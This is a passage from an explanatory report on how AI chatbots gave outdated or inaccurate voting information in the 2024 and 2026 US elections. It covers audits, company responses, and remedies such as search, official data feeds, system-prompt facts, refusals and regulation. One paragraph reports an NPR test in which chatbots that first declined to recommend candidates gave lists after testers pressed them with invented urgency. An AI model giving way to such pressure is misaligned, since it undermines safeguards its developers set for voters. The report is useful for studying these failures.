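| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot | They have five calendar days | A temporary law for 2024–2026 |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any adult US citizen can be the witness | A 2024 law |
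| Pennsylvania | Officials can reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is missing or wrong | That mistake alone is not enough | A 2025 court ruling |

The harm from an out-of-date answer depends on the rule. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so Arizona voters had until Sunday 8 November to fix a signature. The old rule would have given them until Tuesday 10 November, so a voter who relied on it could have been two days late. In Pennsylvania, a voter who believed the old rule would probably just make sure to date the envelope. The Minnesota error could stop someone from voting by mail if they knew no registered voter in the state.

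Arizona's law is temporary, so unless lawmakers extend it, the answer that was wrong in 2026 will be right again at a later election.

The knowledge cutoff explains some of these errors better than others. Arizona moved its primary only months before the test, probably too late to appear in most of the models' training text. Minnesota changed its rule about two years before the test, so the models could have learned it, but many older pages still describe the previous rule.

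### The 2024 tests

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts rated answers from five models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The newsroom Proof News organised the test with a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, as the AI Democracy Projects. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), most of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate.

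Some errors were outdated information. When asked where to vote in a Phoenix zip code, Gemini listed old polling places, many of them outside the area. Others were inventions, such as Llama 2's claim that Californians could vote by text message.

None of the five models gave correct instructions for registering to vote in Nevada. Since 2019, the state has allowed people to register on the day they vote, but four of the models gave a deadline weeks before the election. Llama 2's answer included same-day registration but wrongly added that voters needed proof of residency.

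The cutoff alone can't explain this error, because the change was more than four years old. The answer was once correct for Nevada, so the models may have learned it from older pages. They could also have applied the most common American rule, since more than half of the states close registration before Election Day.

Testers could tell these explanations apart by asking the same question about Minnesota, which has had same-day registration since the 1970s. Very little online text would present Minnesota's earlier rule as current, so a model that also got Minnesota wrong would probably be applying the common rule.

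### Grok and the change of candidate

President Joe Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Kamala Harris. Within hours, users were sharing a false answer from Grok, which was then available only to paying users of the social network X. According to the answer, the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, which implied that the Democrats could no longer replace Biden there. The parties could still name their candidates in all nine states.

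Grok repeated the claim for ten days. On 5 August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington sent an open letter to Elon Musk, asking him to direct users with election questions to a reliable site. Later that month, xAI changed Grok to show a link to Vote.gov, a federal website, before its answers to election questions.

Grok's answer had never been true, so it was not out of date. The deadlines had not yet passed when Grok gave it, and the Democrats had not even formally nominated a candidate. Biden's withdrawal led many people to ask a question that few had asked before, and Grok gave them a definite answer without having the facts.

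*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) covers the same campaign and could help show how models' answers followed the change of candidate. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They sent most of these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. Eight of the models had no internet access, one could search on its own, and the other three were versions of models to which the researchers had added Google search.

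The answers of the models without internet access could reflect Harris's replacement of Biden only if the developers updated those models. The researchers used fixed versions of two of the three Claude models, so the answers of those two could not reflect it. Some models' answers drifted over the months, and some changed abruptly. Some abrupt changes coincided with updates the developers had announced, while others had no known cause.

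None of the study's four analyses measures how often a model still treated Biden as the candidate. The daily queries began two days after he withdrew, so they provide no earlier baseline. The researchers compared how models described the candidates before and after Harris's nomination in August, but they caution that the comparison cannot show what the nomination caused.

Many of the questions also named a candidate, for example by asking for Harris's position on an issue in the 2024 election, and this wording suggests that she may be running. Questions that name no candidate, such as who would win the election, are a better test. The answers are public, so other researchers could count how many named Biden each day, with and without search.

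Models rated the candidates about equally on the adjective "weak", despite the heavy coverage of Biden's age and health. Old information may explain this result. Much of that coverage followed the television debate of 27 June 2024, and most of the models would have missed it because all of them came out before July. Cen and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have added a safeguard on this subject.

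### ISD's audit of six chatbots

De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers from the default free models of six companies. They asked 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Five questions per state contained a false or misleading claim, and the other 15 were ordinary questions about voting, which gave

10 states × 15 questions × 6 models = 900

ordinary answers in English. Analysts compared these with official sources and found that 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate for other reasons. Rounded, the three faulty groups together made up 29% of the answers. The researchers consider the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in total, capable of misleading voters.

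OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, the other four models, ranged from 61% to 66%.

About 30 of DeepSeek's 150 English answers (20%) were outdated. Across all six models, about 54 of 900 answers (6%) were outdated, so DeepSeek gave more than half of them. The rate for the other five models together was about 3%.

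In 36 answers, DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election cycle, possibly because of how the researchers accessed it. They used developer interfaces (APIs) for every model except Meta's, so DeepSeek may have had no system prompt with the date and inferred the year from its training text. DeepSeek's own app might make this mistake less often.

The audit also suggests that answering from memory is risky. All the models could search the web, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete, and among the Spanish ones, fewer than a tenth were. Searching may not explain all of the difference from answers that cited sources, since weaker models may also search less often.

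In Arizona, the six models' accuracy differed by only 23 percentage points, and even GPT-5.5 reached just 70%. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that up-to-date information was hard to find there. In Ohio, accuracy ranged more widely, from 30% to 83%, so differences between the models probably mattered more.

Answers in Spanish were accurate and complete 55% of the time, 16 percentage points less often than in English. Most of the gap came from missing details, but outdated and inaccurate answers were also more common, at 18% in Spanish and 12% in English.

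Answers also depended on how specific the question was. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this exception. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those included the exception.

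The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance. They chose the ten states partly because of recent changes to their rules and disputes over them, so outdated answers are more likely there than in the country as a whole.

### Other tests before the midterms

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a larger test from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about candidates in 63 close races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

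In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers on voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%.

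A voter's choice of product therefore mattered a great deal. But these figures combine outdated answers with all other factual errors, so they don't show whether Claude and Copilot relied on old information more often or made more mistakes of other kinds. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Comparing those dates with the deadlines for earlier elections would show whether Claude had repeated old ones.

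The company Forum AI found a higher error rate in May. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Almost 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is much less useful for judging accuracy, because an answer with no factual errors could still fail on its sources.

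States United reported the lowest error rate. In autumn 2025 it asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries how to register to vote in six states and when those states' primary and general elections were. Factual errors appeared in 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281 answers and 6.9% of Google's 216. In January and February 2026 it asked a wider range of questions about three of those states, and none of the 402 answers contained an error.

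The result is weaker evidence about Google than about ChatGPT, because in early February Google began replacing many of its written election summaries with plain lists of links, which contained no voting information that could be wrong. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 160 answers from ChatGPT and 242 from Google, with written summaries making up only 81 of Google's.

ChatGPT went from about 23 errors in 281 answers to none in 160, an improvement too large to be due to chance. However, the states and questions also changed between the two rounds, so changes to the model may not account for all of the improvement.

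### Incomplete candidate lists

In the same round of tests, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left out people who had declared they were running. States United classified these lists as incomplete, not inaccurate, so the error rate stayed at zero. Its published percentages are consistent with 16 incomplete lists out of 18, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 99%. Incomplete lists were less common for attorney general (35.7%) and secretary of state (28.6%).

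In Arizona, every list of candidates for governor from ChatGPT or Google's written summaries was incomplete, compared with 78% in Michigan and 44% in Pennsylvania. At least nine people had declared that they were running in Arizona, and others could still join the race.

A candidate list can be outdated and miss someone who joined the race after the source page was last edited. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these answers, with more than five Wikipedia links per answer on governors' races. But a model can also omit minor candidates when its information is current. Testers could check when the missing candidates declared. If they declared months earlier but had little support, low prominence would be a better explanation than outdated information.

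The Washington Post asked chatbots for something more difficult, a full voter guide for an address in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe the results from more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots did not name the voter's congressional district in 48% of cases, and when they did, they were wrong 22% of the time. The share of all guides with the wrong district was therefore

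0.52 × 0.22 = 0.114,

or about 11%. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, instead describes the result as "a nearly 48-percent error rate". The 48% were guides that named no district. They failed to help the voter, but they did not name the wrong district.

ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity usually gave no district, so they gave the wrong one least often. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one in five addresses.

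Some of the wrong districts may have been outdated, because several states, including Texas and California, had redrawn their districts since the 2024 election. Comparing the wrong answers with the old maps would show how many. The errors that Schaul and Duncan describe have several causes:

| Error | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode named Steny Hoyer as a candidate in Maryland | Stale | He had held the seat for decades but announced his retirement in January 2026 |
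| AI Mode placed a Maryland address in Hoyer's district | Unclear | The address was in the neighbouring district |
| Claude named two candidates for other offices in Wyoming as candidates for the US Senate | Misplaced | They were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction |
| ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri | Invented | Missouri had no Senate race in 2026 |
| ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Georgia | Bad source | It repeated a mistake from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated |

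The owner of the Georgia website has since corrected the page, but a model that had used an official map would not have made the error.

Incomplete lists matter most in contests that get little press coverage. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing. Voters in these contests may also be less likely to notice that a candidate is missing.

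Refusing to recommend candidates does not always prevent this problem. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes an NPR test of five chatbots on races in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often with testers claiming to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave at least some of the testers' invented voters a list of candidates to consider.

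Survey estimates differ on how many voters asked AI about the midterms. Wilkins cites a Pew survey in which 8% of voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI for this purpose. As with the British surveys, the gap may partly reflect whether people counted AI search summaries.

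### What the companies replied

Several companies objected that the researchers had not tested what the public uses. In 2024 Meta called the AI Democracy Projects' findings "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2 through an API, while the public used Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta told Proof News that Meta AI had mostly directed users to official information when asked the same questions. Proof News argued that voters could still encounter these models in other companies' products, and AlgorithmWatch later made the same argument about Gemini.

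Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman similarly told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the IFPG test, because IFPG had used an API for part of its research. According to Bot Mutiny, IFPG replied that it had checked internally and found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

Both could be right, because one of Claude's safeguards is a link below the answer to a partner site with verified voting information, which does not change the answer itself. The text could be equally inaccurate in both versions, but web users could check it more easily. Other safeguards, such as instructions in the system prompt, could change the text. IFPG would need to publish its comparison for others to judge how large that effect is.

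The Washington Post's results suggest that Claude's errors were not limited to the API. Schaul and Duncan describe the link below Claude's answers, so they probably used the public version. Claude was still one of the two worst at naming the right district. But naming a district is harder than answering most questions about voting rules, so the results do not confirm IFPG's error rate.

OpenAI objected that NPR's attempts to get around refusals did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during a week in late September. This figure does not measure errors in answers to factual questions, which were far more common. Anthropic later reported that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting.

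Asked about Forum AI's study, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors in the voter guides and stopped Alexa from producing them. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships that supply their chatbots with official voting information. ISD collected its answers in June, so its results may not fully reflect these partnerships.

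### Why the error rates differ

The published rates range from 0% to 51%, partly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

| Study | Questions | Products and access | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News, January 2024 | 26 questions a voter might ask | Five models through APIs | Answers that most raters judged inaccurate | 51% |
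| States United, early 2026 | Common questions about three states | Free ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | Answers with a false factual claim | 0% |
| Bloomberg Law on Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections, as part of a wider set on the news | Four chatbots | Answers with a factual error | Almost 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, many with recent changes | Five models through APIs and Meta's chatbot by hand | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answers | 29% |
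| Gardner, October 2026 | Popular searches on how to vote | Seven products, partly through an API | Answers with an outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guides for individual addresses | Six chatbots | Wrong districts, among guides that named one | 22% |

Much of the gap between ISD and IFPG comes from incomplete answers. Excluding these lowers ISD's rate from 29% to 12%, close to IFPG's 13.9%. The two tested different products with different questions, so the similarity may be partly coincidental.

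ISD and IFPG also define misleading answers differently. ISD's 12% includes every outdated or inaccurate answer, whereas IFPG counted only those that could cause a specific problem for a voter, such as a missed deadline. These made up 42% of IFPG's faulty answers (5.9 / 13.9). If the same share applied to ISD's faulty answers, ISD's figure would be about 5%.

ISD counted outdated answers separately, defining them as answers that present old election details or the old version of recently changed laws as current. IFPG grouped them with other inaccurate answers. The AI Democracy Projects and States United rated accuracy without separating outdated facts from other errors.

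Even with a separate category for outdated answers, some errors are hard to classify. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November 2026, one day late, and ISD classified this as inaccurate rather than outdated. But Election Day in 2025 was 4 November, so the model may have combined the old date with the new year.

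## Remedies by developers and regulators

Developers have several ways to keep outdated information from reaching voters. Some work only for certain kinds of change, and most arrangements with official data suppliers cover only the United States.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it misses | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web search | Any change that a current page describes | Questions that trigger no search, or return only old pages | Users worldwide, and developers who switch it on |
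| Official data feed | Voting rules, polling places and some candidate lists | Party policies, leaders and alliances | Mostly American users of the companies' own products |
| Facts in the system prompt | A few important changes of any kind | Everything else | Users of the company's own apps |
| Refusal with a link | Nothing, though it prevents wrong answers | Right answers, which it also withholds | Users of products with the filter |
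| Answer with a date | Nothing, though it warns the voter | The new position | Users of any model that reliably gives dates |
| Retraining or editing | Changes before the new cutoff, or single facts | Later changes | Everyone who uses the new model |

### Live web search

Search is the only remedy that could deal with all four kinds of change during a campaign, but it only helps if the model uses it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with more than 200 questions about the American midterms, each in three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Out of 600 questions, that would leave 48 without a search for Opus and 30 for Sonnet.

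The rate is probably lower for questions about party policy. All three examples that Anthropic published mention the 2026 midterms, which is a strong hint that the model needs recent information, whereas a question like "Does Labour want to abolish tuition fees?" contains no such hint. The test also did not measure whether the answers were right.

A search may fail to find a good current page even when one exists. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article from May 2026, notes that several large news organisations have blocked AI companies from collecting their pages. Assistants then rely more on the pages that remain open. In Forum AI's test, about 15% of all answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Those sources are not necessarily old, but the same lack of accessible news pages could lead an assistant to use an old manifesto that a party has left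 on its website.

Source links help voters check an answer if they open the links and the pages are dated. Search works in any country, but an assistant has fewer current pages to choose from when it searches in a language with little coverage of the election. Developers who build on a model through its API have to enable search themselves.

### Official data feeds

A data feed lets the assistant's software answer a user's question by looking up the relevant entry in an election database that an outside organisation maintains. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two such feeds. Democracy Works, an American nonprofit, works with state and local officials to compile registration rules, deadlines and voting locations, and monitors changes throughout the election period. The Associated Press supplies vote counts after the polls close.

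Google uses similar sources. Richardson (2026) reports in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding data from state and local governments, Democracy Works and the Associated Press to Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. Anthropic instead shows a banner that links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site.

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that other companies had announced less by June 2026. Meta's election statement did not cover safeguards for Meta AI, Microsoft had not updated its plans from the previous cycle, and xAI had no clear election policies. Perplexity's 2024 election hub, which used official data, was no longer active.

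Feeds of voting information do not cover what parties stand for. A feed could have corrected the old date given for Arizona's primary, but a German voter could not have learned from it that the Christian Democrats had loosened the debt brake. Anchor Change, whose author sits on the board of Democracy Works, makes a similar point and describes candidate information as harder to supply than information about voting procedures. The reply is that voting rules are a sensible place to start because they have a single official answer and a mistake about them can cause someone to lose their vote.

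Developers could also use candidate lists to keep answers current. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) reports that TurboVote had added the names of all candidates in federal and state elections. Data that could fill gaps like those in ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor was therefore available two years before the 2026 midterms.

OpenAI offers its US voting information "across languages", which could help Spanish speakers, who received worse answers than English speakers in the June audit. Coverage is much thinner outside the United States. OpenAI provides only the vote counts for Brazil, and web search with links for other countries. Anthropic planned a banner for Brazil. Developers' priorities partly explain the gap, since other countries also have data suppliers. In Britain, for example, the nonprofit Democracy Club collects candidate lists and polling station data and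 offers them to developers.

In their statements, none of the three companies mentions passing these feeds on to developers who use its API. A company that builds its own election chatbot would have to arrange the data itself.

### Facts written into the system prompt

A developer can also correct a model by stating a recent fact in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for some older models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) include the result of the 2024 presidential election and the date of Donald Trump's inauguration. Two newer prompts, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), contain no election facts.

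| Model | Reliable cutoff in its prompt | Age at the midterms | Election facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | End of January 2025 | 21 months | 2024 presidential election |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | 17 months | 2024 presidential election |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 9 months | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | 5 months | None |

According to the programmer Simon Willison, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president without the extra lines in its system prompt, because it combined outdated information with information that he had falsely claimed to win in 2020. Anthropic dropped the lines once a newer cutoff made them unnecessary (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Trump's second inauguration took place four months before the cutoff stated in the prompt, so a model can need a reminder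 even of a very prominent event that its training text should cover.

The published prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 dated 9 November 2026, six days after the midterms, still described only the 2024 election. Users may have got help with the midterms anyway. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the version published for current models is used in some chats with web search turned off, and that the company uses other, unpublished versions when search is on.

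The Opus 5 prompt also includes a notice that is a good example of how to state a fact from after a model's cutoff. It covers Anthropic's suspension of two of its models in June 2026 because of American export controls. The notice gives the dates the suspension began and ended, links to a statement, and includes an instruction to check for newer information when search is available. A notice about a party's change of policy could take the same form.

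There would be far too many such notices, however. The Wahl-O-Mat put 38 statements to the parties before the 2025 German election, and Tangian's analysis covered 28 parties. That makes

38 × 28 = 1,064 positions.

At 20 words per position, one country would need about 21,000 words in the system prompt, and the model would process them even for questions unrelated to politics. The software could add only the positions relevant to a question, which would be retrieval, but someone would still have to maintain the database. Anthropic notes that changes to its apps' system prompts do not apply to its API, so developers who use the API have to write their own corrections.

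### Refusal with a link

In 2024, Google made Gemini refuse many election questions. When Tech Monitor asked it how to register to vote in the UK, Gemini suggested trying Google Search. This avoided giving voters an outdated deadline, but left them to find the answer themselves, without a link to the official registration page.

Google has since relaxed this policy. In June 2026, Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode answered election questions, while Google's ordinary results still showed no AI content for those questions. In September, Google announced that it would add official election data to AI Overviews as well.

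Whether refusal is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to a voter, a wrong answer does harm *h*, and a share *e* of answers are wrong. After a refusal, a share *c* of voters follow the link and find the right answer. Answering is better when

(1 − e) − e × h > c, which means h < (1 − e − c) / e.

In the largest test before the midterms, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were wrong (*e* = 0.139). If 30% of voters followed the link, refusal would be better only if a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right one did good (*h* > 0.561 / 0.139). For Claude, which got one in three answers wrong, the limit for *h* would be only 1.1.

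A wrong deadline can prevent someone from voting, so an assistant without reliable data on deadlines can reasonably refuse to answer and link to the official page. This is harder to justify for party policies, where a link is less useful because no official page lists each party's current positions and a voter may have to read several manifestos.

A filter also has to detect relevant questions that do not mention an election, such as what the Christian Democrats think of the debt brake. In 2024, Copilot's filter missed some questions about parties.

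Anthropic now has Claude partly refuse to give voting advice. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude can help voters compare their options and can name a matching candidate or position, but not a party, even if the user asks which party fits. This would prevent it from recommending a party that has withdrawn. The rule suits American elections better than Hungarian ones, where voters cast one of their two votes for a party list.

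### Answers that state their date

Anthropic's prompts also contain general instructions about old information. In the prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic instructs Claude to give the latest information from before its cutoff, mention that it may be outdated and point to web search. Claude should neither confirm nor deny later events that it cannot check. This should stop it from telling a user that a party still holds a position when the user has just read that the party changed it.

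The model still has to identify which facts could have changed. The prompt gives current officeholders as its example, and the model may not treat a question about a party's long-standing policy on university fees the same way. The statement on Anthropic's election safeguards gives no figures on how often Claude includes the warning when it should.

If every answer carried the same warning, users would probably stop reading it. The date of the source is more useful, as in the debt brake example, because it shows the voter which period to check.

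### Retraining and editing

Retraining gives a model a later cutoff. In October 2024, Anthropic said it sent users to official voting information because its models were "not trained frequently enough" to provide real-time information. The gap between cutoff and release has since shrunk. According to Willison, Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about eight months after its reliable cutoff. Opus 4.7 followed in April, less than three months after its reliable cutoff.

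This remedy reaches developers and users in every country, but only if they switch to the new model, and many may not. In November 2026, Anthropic was still updating the prompts for all four models in the table, including Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended 21 months earlier. However often a company retrains, its newest model will miss the last weeks of a campaign.

A cheaper option is a small amount of extra training on recent answers, which made Llama 2 default to newer facts in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Researchers have also developed methods to edit a single fact. These treat one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table. If *k* is the list of numbers that represents a party's name and *W* is the layer's matrix of parameters, the layer produces *Wk*, which leads to the old leader's name. Suppose that *v* is the output that would lead to the new leader's name. The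 simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. Inputs orthogonal to *k* keep their old outputs, but the outputs for inputs similar to *k* also change, so an edit about one Green party might affect another. More refined methods, such as ROME from 2022, are designed to limit this side effect.

A larger problem is that one change in a party has many consequences. Researchers have found that edited models often repeat the new fact but fail on questions that follow from it. After an edit to the leader's name, a model might still describe the old leader's policies or deputy. Editing avoids retraining, but so does a line in the system prompt, which a developer can date and later remove. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention editing in their 2026 election statements.

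### A dated record of party positions

Search, manifesto tools and dated answers would all work better with a reliable public record of what each party currently supports. Each entry would need the party's own words, a link to the source, the date the position began and, if the party has replaced it, the date it ended. Tests by Ahmed and colleagues suggest the end date would help models most.

The workload looks manageable. If parties reversed 5% of the 1,064 positions in the German example each year, the record would need about 53 changes, or about one a week. Finding the changes would take more work than entering them, because staff would have to check every position.

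Parties could keep a record of their own policies, since they know them best and the German voting guide Wahl-O-Mat already relies on their answers. But a party has little reason to record the day it dropped a popular promise, and voters may distrust a record that parties control. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that over 60% of the young people in a survey tended to ignore what parties and politicians said because they did not know whether to trust them. Only four parties had signed the charity's honest campaigning pledge at the 2024 election, and Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats had not.

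Electoral bodies are better placed to record facts that require no judgement. Britain's Electoral Commission already keeps a register of parties and their leaders, and election officials publish the final candidate lists. Date-stamped feeds from these sources would have prevented some of the errors in Wales and Hungary. Deciding whether a party has abandoned a policy or only reworded it would draw electoral bodies into political disputes.

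Organisations that run voting advice applications have the most relevant experience because they already collect positions from all parties under the same rules, though usually only before an election. They could ask the parties to confirm or change their answers every few months, publish each change with its date, and list parliamentary votes separately. They still face disputes over fairness. In 2019 a German court briefly stopped the Wahl-O-Mat after the small party Volt complained that users could compare only eight parties at a time. A record of party information seems most likely to earn trust if officials supply lists of leaders and candidates, parties supply their own statements, and an independent editor dates the changes under published rules.

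### European Union law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It is the first generative AI service in this category (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

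A chatbot can count as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* explains that the Commission sees ChatGPT as a hybrid service because it can search the web as well as generate answers. This reasoning might not cover assistants that answer only from memory, which are the most prone to giving out-of-date information.

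OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with its obligations for ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, including to elections, and pay for independent audits. The DSA does not require every answer to be current, but OpenAI could find it hard to defend a risk assessment that ignored outdated election answers. Non-binding European Commission guidelines from 2024 also recommend that generative AI draw on official sources for election information and warn users about possible errors.

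The designation covers ChatGPT but not other companies' products that use OpenAI's models. Claude has no such designation. Google Search has had one since 2023, so Google already has to consider the risks of its AI summaries.

The EU's AI Act does even less about outdated answers. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for this summary includes the latest date of data collection. Other developers can tell from this date how recent a model's information could be, but not whether its effective cutoff is earlier.

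The Act has stricter rules, including on accuracy, for high-risk systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote. A general assistant isn't intended to do this, but a tool that recommends parties might be covered. The stricter rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

### British law

British law has a similar gap. The regulator Ofcom treats chatbots that search several websites as search services under the Online Safety Act, but the duties of such services mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children. An out-of-date candidate list falls into neither category. Full Fact's *The Elections Bill* argues that the Act does not address the harm that misinformation can do to democracy.

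The government's Representation of the People Bill could have changed this, but Full Fact reports that key amendments on online safety and media literacy failed because they were outside the bill's scope. Full Fact's own amendment would have made social media companies label AI-generated content and help users judge what they read, but it would not have required chatbots to update their answers to voters about parties.

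After the Scottish test, Demos urged the government to close the regulatory gap on AI services, Local Government Lawyer reports. The Electoral Commission has also called for duties on AI firms. Most election law on false statements deals with deliberate ones, so a duty would need to cover unintentional errors to reduce outdated answers.

### Audits and the case against regulation

Independent audits would show whether the companies' measures work. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, proposes that governments require companies to adopt internal policies on elections and voting advice, and that outsiders audit both the policies and the advice. A politically independent communications regulator could supervise this. Where no such regulator exists, governments or companies could give universities and civil society groups money and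 access to data, or companies could hire their own auditors, as the DSA requires.

To measure stale knowledge, an audit would have to count old answers separately, as the Vietnamese province test did, and ask enough questions. If 6% of answers are outdated, as in the June audit of American voting rules, measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.02² ≈ 542 questions.

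Repeating the test in all 24 official EU languages would take about 13,000. An annual audit could also miss a national campaign entirely. Auditors paid by the company they examine may be reluctant to criticise it, which is a reason to let outside researchers repeat the tests.

Brazil took a stricter approach in March 2026, when its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving voting advice. The ban should stop a chatbot from recommending a party that has left the race, but it could still describe a party's abandoned policy as current when answering a factual question.

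Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because chatbots can explain politics at a voter's level and at any time. Traditional voting advice applications mostly attract people who are already educated and interested in politics. Strict liability for errors could lead companies to refuse election questions, as Google did in 2024. A small team like wahl.chat's might not be able to afford an audit.

A stronger objection is that a regulator who punishes wrong answers about parties must first decide what each party's position is. After the German vote on the debt brake, a government agency might have had to rule on whether the Christian Democrats had kept their promise. Companies can also improve their answers without a legal duty to do so, and ChatGPT's answers about American voting rules got better between 2025 and 2026.

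But that improvement came in a country where companies had strong reasons to prepare. Anchor Change suspects the Scottish election was not a high enough priority for them. Regulators could avoid judging party positions by setting rules only for the process. They could require large providers to test their assistants before each national election in the languages voters use, publicly report outdated answers separately from other errors, and correct voting rules and candidate lists within a fixed time after an official source changes. For party policies, regulators could require only that assistants show the source and its date.
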